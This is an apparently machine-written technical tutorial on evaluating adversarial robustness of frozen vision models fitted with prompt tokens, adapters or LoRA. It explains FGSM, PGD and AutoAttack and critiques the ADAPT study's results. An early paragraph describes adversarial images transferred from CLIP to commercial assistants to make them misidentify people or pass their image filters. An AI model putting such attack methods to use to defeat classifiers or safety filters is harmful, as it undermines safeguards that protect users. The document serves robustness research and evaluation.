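# Testing whether prompts and adapters make a frozen model robust to adversarial attack

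## Frozen models, small added modules and adversarial attacks

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small change chosen to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The picture still looks the same to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by shifting each pixel's value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

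Adversarial attacks are still a largely unsolved problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a standard attack on openly available CLIP models, which match images with text. They gave the resulting images to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make them misidentify people or accept images their filters should reject. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

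The best-established defence, adversarial training, retrains a whole network on adversarial images. To reduce computation, many papers now propose leaving a large pretrained model unchanged (the *frozen backbone*) and training only a small added part (the *added module*), which is meant to make the model robust. The module may do so, or it may only make one particular attack fail. Both outcomes produce the same high number in a results table, so telling them apart requires knowing how the authors attacked the model.

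### The budget and the two basic attacks

Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and correct label $y$, an attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ and no pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the *perturbation budget*. Papers usually give $\varepsilon$ in 255ths of the pixel range, such as 8/255 (about 0.031). Limiting the largest single change is the $\ell_\infty$ rule. Some papers instead use the $\ell_2$ rule, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the two kinds of budget are not comparable. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack.

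Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the sum by roughly 4,700 times the average weight size, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

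Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from this. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves each pixel by the full budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

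Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection, written $\Pi$ below.
4. Repeat from step 2. PGD-10 means ten repetitions.

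$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it does not carry over to a defended model whose gradients are abnormal.

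The same paper wrote adversarial training as a single min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\right)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, for each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack tested.

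With a frozen backbone, $\theta$ stays fixed and the minimisation runs over the module's parameters alone. The inner maximisation should still go through the backbone and the module together, but in some published defences it did not.

### Where each module enters the computation

Small modules are appealing mostly because they save storage. Full retraining produces a separate copy of the model for every task. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, trained about 820,000 parameters for each task against 86 million for the full model, a little under 1%. The saving matters more as models grow. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, calculated that 100 adapted versions of the language model GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with their method and 35 terabytes as full copies. But each image still has to pass through the entire backbone,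 and Eskandar and colleagues state that prompt tuning saves no time in training or in use.

The simplest module is a *pixel prompt*, a fixed pattern $v$ added to every image $x$, so that the frozen model receives $x+v$. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) got their best results from a frame 30 pixels wide around the edge of a 224-by-224 image. The frame has 69,840 trainable numbers. They wanted to adapt models to new tasks, not to make them robust to attack.

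*Prompt tokens* enter one stage later. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the sequence of tokens through a stack of layers in which the tokens influence one another. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, put extra trainable tokens into that sequence. In the shallow version they join the patch tokens $E_0$ and the classification token $x_0$ at the first layer only:

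$$[x_1, Z_1, E_1] = L_1([x_0, P, E_0])$$

Here $P$ stands for the trainable tokens, $L_1$ for the first layer and $Z_1$ for that layer's outputs for those tokens. In the deep version, every layer receives a new set of tokens, and the outputs of the previous set are discarded. Fifty tokens add 0.04% to the parameters of a base-size transformer in the shallow version and 0.53% in the deep one. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) surveys some later designs that use a small network to generate the tokens from each image. With these designs, an attacker who changes the image's pixels can influence the answer through both the patches and the prompt.

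A *learned text prompt* belongs to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. To classify a picture, CLIP turns it into a vector $z$ and turns a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector $w_i$. It then compares directions. The cosine similarity $\cos(w_i, z)$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

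$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, z)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, z)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a constant learned during CLIP's training that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, points out that this method of classification amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) replaced the words around the class name with trainable vectors, 16 by default, and froze both encoders. Such a prompt changes only the class vectors $w_i$, so an attack still acts through the same path from pixels to $z$.

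Adapters and LoRA sit inside the layers. The *adapter* of Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, squeezes a layer's $d$-dimensional output down to a much smaller dimension, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ dimensions and adds it to what came in. Their transformer layers each hold two of these, and the additions come to between 0.5% and 8% of the original parameters. *LoRA* instead places two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ beside a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

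$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

After training, a developer can store the sum $W_0 + BA$ as a single matrix. The module is then no longer separate, so any attack on the merged model includes it.

None of these modules adds much robustness by itself. Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, trained prompt tokens, two kinds of adapter and LoRA on clean images, then attacked them with five-step PGD at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. On the natural-image tasks, LoRA's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 42.3%, a loss of 37 points, while the same backbone with only a new final classifier lost 36.6 points. Any real gain has to come from how the module is trained or from other components added around it.

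### What the attack passes through

The *defended model* consists of the backbone, the added module and any step that selects among prompts, averages predictions or adjusts something for each input when the system runs. A *test-time defence* is one that computes something new for every image at inference, such as a freshly tuned prompt.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes images on one model and uses them against another, as Zhang and colleagues did with CLIP.

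For frozen backbones, it also matters greatly which model is used to compute the attack. A *base-model attack* computes its images on the backbone without the defence and then tests the defended model on them. An *end-to-end attack* computes gradients through the whole defended model or queries it directly. The base-model attack is a transfer attack, because its gradient comes from a different function than the one being tested. It is easy to mistake for a white-box test because whoever runs it has all the weights.

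The difference can be large even for modules not designed as defences. Ruan and colleagues found that a LoRA model's accuracy, averaged over 19 datasets, was 53.1% on adversarial images computed on the backbone with only a new final classifier, and 32.0% on images computed on the LoRA model itself. The difference can be even larger for prompt tokens trained to be robust. Eskandar and colleagues measured 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under base-model PGD and 1.2% under end-to-end PGD.

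*Gradient masking* is a separate failure in which the defended model's own gradients do not lead to adversarial images that nevertheless exist. Eskandar and colleagues call their gap gradient masking, but the term fits only loosely, because PGD worked very well once its gradients passed through the prompt. In strict masking, even end-to-end PGD makes little progress, and the attacker has to change the loss, approximate the gradient or do without it. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is an *adaptive attack*, and an end-to-end attack is the most basic kind.

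Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no change within the budget causes an error. An attack tries only some of the possible changes. If it succeeds, the image is vulnerable, but if it fails, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. Mądry and colleagues raised this problem when criticising earlier work on attacks and defences, pointing out that nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the worst example.

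AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run without hand tuning, is stronger than any attack used in the comparisons above, but even it can leave the bound loose. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that builds an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did.

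### Two studies of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of masking produced by the defence's own design. The cause could be an operation with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When a step had no usable derivative, they ran it normally in the forward direction and used a smooth approximation to compute gradients. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, showed no sign of obfuscated gradients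 and kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

Two years later, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, but this made surprisingly little difference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The original authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler and needed no new techniques, and were usually close to plain gradient descent with a better-chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the entire defence, including preprocessing, whenever gradients can pass through it, and tuning the attack to each defence by hand. The later success of automated search somewhat weakens the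 case for tuning by hand, but does little to justify testing only the backbone. These two studies set the standard for judging a defence built from a prompt or an adapter, which is that its authors must have made a serious attempt to break the complete defended model.

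## Attacking through the prompt tokens of a vision transformer

Prompt tokens are easy to leave out of an attack by accident because they are a small set of numbers stored separately from the backbone, which runs without them. Attack software given only the backbone will produce adversarial images for it with no sign that anything is missing. If those images do little harm to the prompted model, the results table will show a high robust accuracy.

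### The gradient with and without the prompt

Let $f(x)$ be the backbone without a prompt and $f(\theta_p, x)$ the same backbone with its trained tokens $\theta_p$. A base-model attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f(x+\delta), y\right)$$

and an end-to-end attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f(\theta_p, x+\delta), y\right)$$

In both cases, the prompted model then has to classify $x+\delta$. The PGD loop for the end-to-end attack is the usual one, except that each step runs the image and the tokens through the whole model, including the trained classification head, before backpropagating to the pixels. The tokens take part in the computation but do not change:

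$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(\theta_p, x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

The trained tokens are the same for every image, and a constant added to a function's output has no effect on its gradient, so leaving them out may look harmless. But the tokens act inside the attention layers. There, each image token $i$ computes a query $q_i$, compares it with the key $k_j$ of every token, and takes an average of the values $v_j$, weighted by how well query and key match. Prompt tokens add their own keys $k^p_m$ and values $v^p_m$ to that average. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result is

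$$h_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j} v_j + \sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k^p_m} v^p_m}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j} + \sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k^p_m}}$$

Even where the prompt's keys and values are constants, the query $q_i$ depends on the pixels, so changing the image changes how strongly each patch attends to the prompt. Removing the prompt eliminates that path and changes every weight in the average, which affects all the later layers.

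A toy model with two inputs is enough to make the attack miss completely. Its margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong:

$$m(x, p) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 + p_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1 + p_2) - 0.2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The image is $x = (0.5, 1.3)$, the budget is 0.4 and the prompt is $p = (1, -1)$. Without the prompt, only the $x_2$ term is active, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the attacker lowers $x_2$ to 0.9. With the prompt, only the $x_1$ term is active, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the attacker lowers $x_1$ to 0.1.

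| Image | Margin of the bare model | Margin of the prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.5, 1.3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After the attack without the prompt, (0.5, 0.9) | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| After the attack through the prompt, (0.1, 1.3) | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The attack without the prompt breaks the bare model but does not change the prompted model's margin. A larger budget would not help, because lowering $x_2$ further has no effect on that margin. A random start would break the prompted model about one time in eight, when it put $x_1$ below 0.2, but the gradient steps would contribute nothing.

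The prompt provides some protection in this example. The bare model fails once $x_2$ drops by more than 0.1, while the prompted model fails only once $x_1$ drops by more than 0.3. The base-model attack does not show this improvement or its limit.

An evaluator can avoid the mistake by wrapping the defended model in a single function that takes raw pixels and returns the final class scores, and giving the attack access only to that function. The function should match the defended model's accuracy on unattacked test images. If a small network generates the prompt tokens from each image, the gradient has to pass through that network too.

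### Adversarial training that left the prompt out

Eskandar and colleagues measured the effect of this omission on ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which they adapted to CIFAR-10. In the smaller of two setups, they trained tokens at the first layer and a new linear classification head. In the larger one, they added tokens to the keys and values of every layer and also trained the patch embedding, the part of the backbone that turns image patches into tokens.

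The larger setup trains about 820,000 parameters, and the same setup without the patch embedding trains about 230,000. The embedding therefore accounts for roughly 590,000, or 72%, of the trained parameters. This means that "prompt tuning" here mostly trains parameters outside the prompt, and the backbone is not completely frozen.

They first combined prompt tokens with two existing defences, conventional adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's predictions.

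With prompt tokens at the first layer, adversarial training kept 87.62% accuracy under PGD-10 and 78.92% under FGSM when the attacks used the base model's gradients. When the gradient passed through the prompt, PGD-10 reduced accuracy to 1.15%. With TRADES, accuracy was 79.65% under FGSM with the base model's gradients and 1.01% under PGD-10 with gradients through the prompt.

The larger setup did hardly any better. With adversarial training, accuracy was 94.84% on clean images, 82.49% under base-model FGSM and 3.04% under end-to-end PGD-10. With TRADES, accuracy was 92.64% on clean images, 89.65% under base-model PGD-10, 85.93% under base-model FGSM and 3.17% under end-to-end PGD-10.

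The way these baselines produce their training images probably explains the collapse. They evidently attacked the model without its prompt, since taking the gradient through the prompt is the main thing that Eskandar and colleagues' own method adds. Training then amounts to

$$\min_{\theta_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(f(\theta_p, x+\delta^*(x)), y\right)\right], \qquad \delta^*(x) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f(x+\delta), y\right)$$

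The change $\delta^*$ does not depend on $\theta_p$. In real adversarial training, the attack changes with the model, so the training images soon include attacks on any weakness that training creates. Here almost everything that determines the attack stays fixed, so the min-max problem becomes ordinary training on a nearly fixed set of altered images. The prompt learns to classify these images, and the prompted model then correctly classifies the similar images that base-model PGD produces at test time.

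### Gradient masking or a failed transfer attack

Eskandar and colleagues found that one-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD, and they diagnose *shattered gradients*, a form of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack outperforming a multi-step attack as a warning sign, because the multi-step attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, its search has probably become stuck.

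The diagnosis is understandable because the definition is broad. It covers gradients that are "nonexistent or incorrect", including those of smooth functions where following the gradient does not lead to a high loss. Eskandar and colleagues plotted the loss of an adversarially trained prompt along two directions. The loss hardly rose along the direction that base-model PGD found but rose steeply along the end-to-end direction. To someone running only base-model PGD, the prompt seems to have hidden the direction that raises the loss.

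However, the warning sign applies to white-box attacks, and neither attack in the comparison was a white-box attack on the prompted model. Both used the gradient of $f(x)$, which was correct but belonged to a different function, as in the toy example. Once Eskandar and colleagues used the gradient of $f(\theta_p, x)$, ordinary PGD brought accuracy close to 1% in only ten steps. They did not have to approximate a derivative, average over randomness or change the loss.

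The base-model attack may instead have been a transfer attack that failed. This would also explain why FGSM did better than PGD, because one-step attacks often transfer better than many-step attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained two copies of the Inception v3 image classifier from different random starting points. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy, 56% also fooled the other. The figure was 46% for a basic many-step attack and 13% for a many-step attack aimed at the least likely class.

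*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong et al., 2017) found the same pattern in a larger comparison. For attacks made on Inception v3, FGSM fooled that model on 72.3% of images and a ten-step attack fooled it on all of them. On Inception v4, the same adversarial images succeeded 28.2% of the time for FGSM and 22.8% for the ten-step attack. FGSM transferred better in 22 of the 24 pairs of source and target models.

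The pattern extends to vision transformers. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) computed attacks on a convolutional network and tried them on nine other models, some of them transformers. FGSM fooled each of the nine more often than PGD did, by 3.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

The usual explanation is that each further step overfits the image to peculiarities of the source model that other models may not share. Dong and colleagues observed that transfer success fell gradually as they increased the number of steps from one to ten, and *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports the same decline for models that combine sound and video. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that many small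 steps produce changes whose parts depend more on one another than those produced by a single step of the same total length. Such changes are more likely to fail on another network.

The size of the change may matter too. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD can change many pixels by much less. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, FGSM transferred better than PGD at every budget, but PGD's changes were also 21.4% smaller on average.

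This evidence does not fit the prompt experiment perfectly, because most of it concerns separately trained networks. The bare and prompted models share nearly all their weights, so one might expect attacks to transfer much better between them. The training procedure may explain why they didn't, because the prompt was trained on images from the base-model attack. It may also have contributed to the gap between FGSM and PGD, if the training images came from PGD and prepared the prompt less well for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks can likewise give limited protection against many-step ones. They trained a network on one-step attacks of randomly varying size, up to 16/255. At 16/255, it kept 73.9% accuracy under the same kind of one-step attack but 23.2% under the basic many-step attack.

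Eskandar and colleagues' black-box tests further support the transfer reading. RayS attacks the prompt and backbone together by repeatedly querying the defended model, using only its predicted labels and no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 5.06% against conventionally trained prompts at every layer. End-to-end PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to about 3%, whereas under strict gradient masking one would expect it to fail and RayS to succeed.

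AdaEA is also a transfer attack, but it is designed to transfer well and computes its images on a group of other models. It reduced accuracy to 66.55%, whereas the base-model attacks left it above 82%.

Two experiments that need little compute could settle the question. The first is to run FGSM and PGD through the prompt. If PGD then does more damage than FGSM, the warning sign disappears. The second is to keep attacking the bare backbone but add momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. In most of Dong and colleagues' transfer tests, momentum more than doubled the success rate of the many-step attack. If accuracy drops well below the 78.92% that FGSM left, poor transfer was at least part of the problem.

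The existing evidence favours the transfer interpretation. The distinction matters in practice because an evaluator who suspects shattered gradients might spend days approximating a gradient that is already available. The prompts are not robust under either interpretation.

### Training through the prompt

Eskandar and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, uses the end-to-end attack during training. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current prompted model to obtain attacked images $x'_p$, and then updates the tokens, the patch embedding and the classification head to reduce

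$$L_{\mathrm{ADAPT}} = L\left(f(\theta_p, x), y\right) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which has two versions. ADAPT-CE uses the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(\theta_p, x'_p), y)$, so it rewards the correct label. ADAPT-KL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the attacked and clean images, so it rewards consistency between them, much as TRADES does.

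The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. When a model has a prompt, every attack on it goes through the prompt. CW is PGD with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Method | Trained parameters | Clean | PGD-10 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, prompts | 820,000 | 94.84% | 3.04% | 0.67% | 1.7% |
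| TRADES, prompts | 820,000 | 92.64% | 3.17% | 1.85% | 4.2% |
| ADAPT-CE, prompts | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% | 35.94% | 19.90% |
| ADAPT-KL, prompts | 820,000 | 68.43% | 40.21% | 35.9% | 18.05% |
| Adversarial training, full model | 86 million | 82.42% | 53.41% | 46.67% | 34.77% |
| TRADES, full model | 86 million | 84.02% | 54.19% | 47.45% | 36.48% |

A ten-step attack reduces the accuracy of conventionally trained prompts to nearly zero but leaves ADAPT with about 40%. ADAPT's clean accuracy is 16 to 26 points lower than that of adversarially trained prompts, although those prompts lose most of their accuracy when the attacker includes the prompt in the attack.

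Eskandar and colleagues describe 40% as competitive with training the full model. That is generous, since ADAPT trails the full model by 13 to 16 points under PGD-10 and by 15 to 18 points under AutoAttack. ADAPT also took longer to train in their experiments, at 18 hours against 11 to 13, despite making half as many passes through the data.

A larger backbone helped only slightly. ADAPT-KL reached 41.16% accuracy under PGD-10 with ViT-L, which has 307 million parameters, and 36.1% with the smaller ViT-S. On CIFAR-100, ADAPT-CE kept 22.15% accuracy, compared with 32.89% for the fully trained model. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ADAPT-KL kept 37.61%, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model.

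How much of the improvement comes from the tokens? Eskandar and colleagues trained several combinations of parts on CIFAR-10, always with a new classification head, and attacked each with end-to-end PGD-10:

| Trained parts | Parameters | ADAPT-CE | ADAPT-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the first layer | 19,000 | 15.24% | 9.54% |
| Tokens at every layer | 230,000 | 26.75% | 29.25% |
| Tokens at the first layer and patch embedding | 600,000 | 29.44% | 30.31% |
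| Tokens at every layer and patch embedding | 820,000 | 38.27% | 40.21% |

Changing the patch embedding helps about as much as adding tokens to all the later layers. If a deployment must leave every backbone weight unchanged, the relevant result is therefore 27% to 29%, even before AutoAttack.

Eskandar and colleagues suspected that tokens at the first layer do poorly because they only change the input to a vulnerable feature extractor, whereas tokens at later layers change the extractor itself. Adding tokens at later layers also adds parameters, so they ran another experiment with the total fixed at 96 tokens and about 81,000 trained parameters. They put all 96 tokens at the first layer, then 48 at each of the first two, and so on until there were eight at each of the twelve layers.

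| Layers with tokens | Tokens per layer | Clean | End-to-end PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 27.33% | 18.34% |
| 2 | 48 | 32.74% | 21.07% |
| 4 | 24 | 40.03% | 24.83% |
| 6 | 16 | 40.78% | 25.49% |
| 8 | 12 | 41.14% | 25.68% |
| 12 | 8 | 40.24% | 25.17% |

Placement matters, since every row has the same number of parameters, but nearly all of the gain comes from the first four layers. Clean accuracy rises along with robust accuracy. With all the tokens at the first layer, robust accuracy is about 67% of clean accuracy, and with tokens at every layer it is about 63%. Spreading the tokens across layers makes the classifier more accurate, but the images it classifies correctly are no harder to attack.

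### The drop under AutoAttack

AutoAttack reduces ADAPT-CE's accuracy from 38.27% under PGD-10 to 19.90%, a loss of 18.4 points. The fully trained model, which has no prompt, falls by almost the same amount, from 53.41% to 34.77%, so the gap cannot come only from the prompt making PGD less effective. The prompted model does lose a larger share of its PGD-10 accuracy (48%, against 35% for full training), so the prompt may widen the gap.

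Other work suggests that the fully trained models' results are themselves unusual. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 51.7% under PGD-10 and 47.6% under AutoAttack, a difference of only 4 points. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the same architecture at the same budget with four combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and all four models scored between 46% and 49% under AutoAttack. If Eskandar and colleagues used the same budget, their fully trained models score 10 to 14 points lower than these under AutoAttack, although they match Shao and colleagues' model under PGD-10.

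The discrepancy is even larger on Imagenette, where the fully trained model in the ADAPT study kept 16.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59% to 67% for Mo and colleagues' models.

Differences in training could explain some of this. Mo and colleagues found that ViT-B fell to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, when they trained it without limiting the size of the gradients. They also replaced the usual 16-by-16 patches with 4-by-4 patches to suit the small images. But a weaker training recipe would normally lower the PGD result too, and that result looks ordinary on CIFAR-10.

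The weak baselines have the opposite problem, since they score higher under AutoAttack than under CW. TRADES with prompts scores 4.2% under AutoAttack, 3.17% under PGD-10 and 1.85% under CW. Adversarial training with prompts scores 1.7% under AutoAttack and 0.67% under CW. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and counts an image as robust only if every one of its attacks fails, so a model should rarely score higher under it than under a ten-step attack.

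One possible reason is that AutoAttack ran on only part of the test set because it is slow. With 1,000 images, the standard error at this level would be about 0.6 points. Chance could then explain the one-point difference from PGD-10 but is unlikely to explain the 2.35-point difference from CW.

A different budget for AutoAttack also cannot explain both its weakness against the poor baselines and its unusual strength against the fully trained models, because a smaller budget would explain only the first and a larger one only the second. The appendix covers model sizes and training time but does not resolve the conflict.

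The 19.90% figure is still the best available upper bound on ADAPT-CE's robust accuracy, provided AutoAttack used the stated threat model. The comparison with full training is less certain. Eskandar and colleagues have released their code, so an evaluator could rerun PGD-10, CW and AutoAttack on the same images with the same budget and check whether either of the simpler attacks succeeded on any image where AutoAttack failed.

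## Running AutoAttack and deciding whether it is enough

ADAPT-CE kept only about half as much accuracy under AutoAttack as under ten-step PGD, and large drops are common. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on 49 models from recent defence papers, without adjusting it for any of the defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

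Croce and Hein give three reasons why evaluations with PGD overestimate robustness. The step size is fixed, the usual loss can stop providing a gradient, and researchers tend to run PGD alone or beside weaker versions of itself. AutoAttack therefore combines two improved forms of PGD with two attacks that work differently. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not argue that it is the strongest possible attack.

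### Auto-PGD with cross-entropy

The first attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), adds momentum to PGD and sets its own step size. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step to a point $u$, moves three quarters of the way there, and adds a quarter of the previous move:

$$u_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \eta_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + 0.75\,(u_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\right)$$

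The step size $\eta$ starts at twice the budget, which is enough to carry a pixel from one limit to the other. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 must have raised it.
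- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss found so far. The long first stretch of iterations explores the permitted region, and later, shorter ones refine the best point.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where an extremely large fixed step happened to work best.

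Better steps do not help if the loss has no gradient. Write $z_i$ for the model's raw score for class $i$ (its *logit*) and $p_i$ for the probability that the softmax computes from the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant makes the model this certain without changing any predictions.

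Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero for almost every input value, so PGD barely lowered the model's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy, even though it left the classifier's decisions unchanged.

### The targeted DLR loss

The second attack runs APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. For a target class $t$, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) is

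$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \frac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit, $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest and $z_{\pi_4}$ the fourth largest. Raising the loss pushes the target's score above the correct class's score.

If every logit $z_i$ becomes $a z_i + b$, with $a$ positive, the constant $b$ cancels within both differences and $a$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. With logits of 10, 8, 5 and 3, where the first class is correct and the second is the target, the loss is $-2/6$, or about −0.33. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-200/600$, so the loss is unchanged. Under cross-entropy, the same scaling raises the probability of the correct class from 87% to a value that the computer rounds to 100%, and the gradient disappears.

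This loss needs at least four classes, and the untargeted version, which has $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$ in the denominator, needs at least three. No loss that is unchanged by shifting and rescaling the logits can work for two classes, because it would depend only on which logit is larger and so give no gradient. On a two-class dataset, an evaluator can use the plain difference $z_t - z_y$ instead and also try cross-entropy with the logits divided by several constants.

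### FAB and Square

The *fast adaptive boundary* attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The targeted version used in AutoAttack works on the boundary between the correct class and one target class:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point near it.
2. Use the gradient of $z_y - z_t$ to approximate the boundary by a flat surface.
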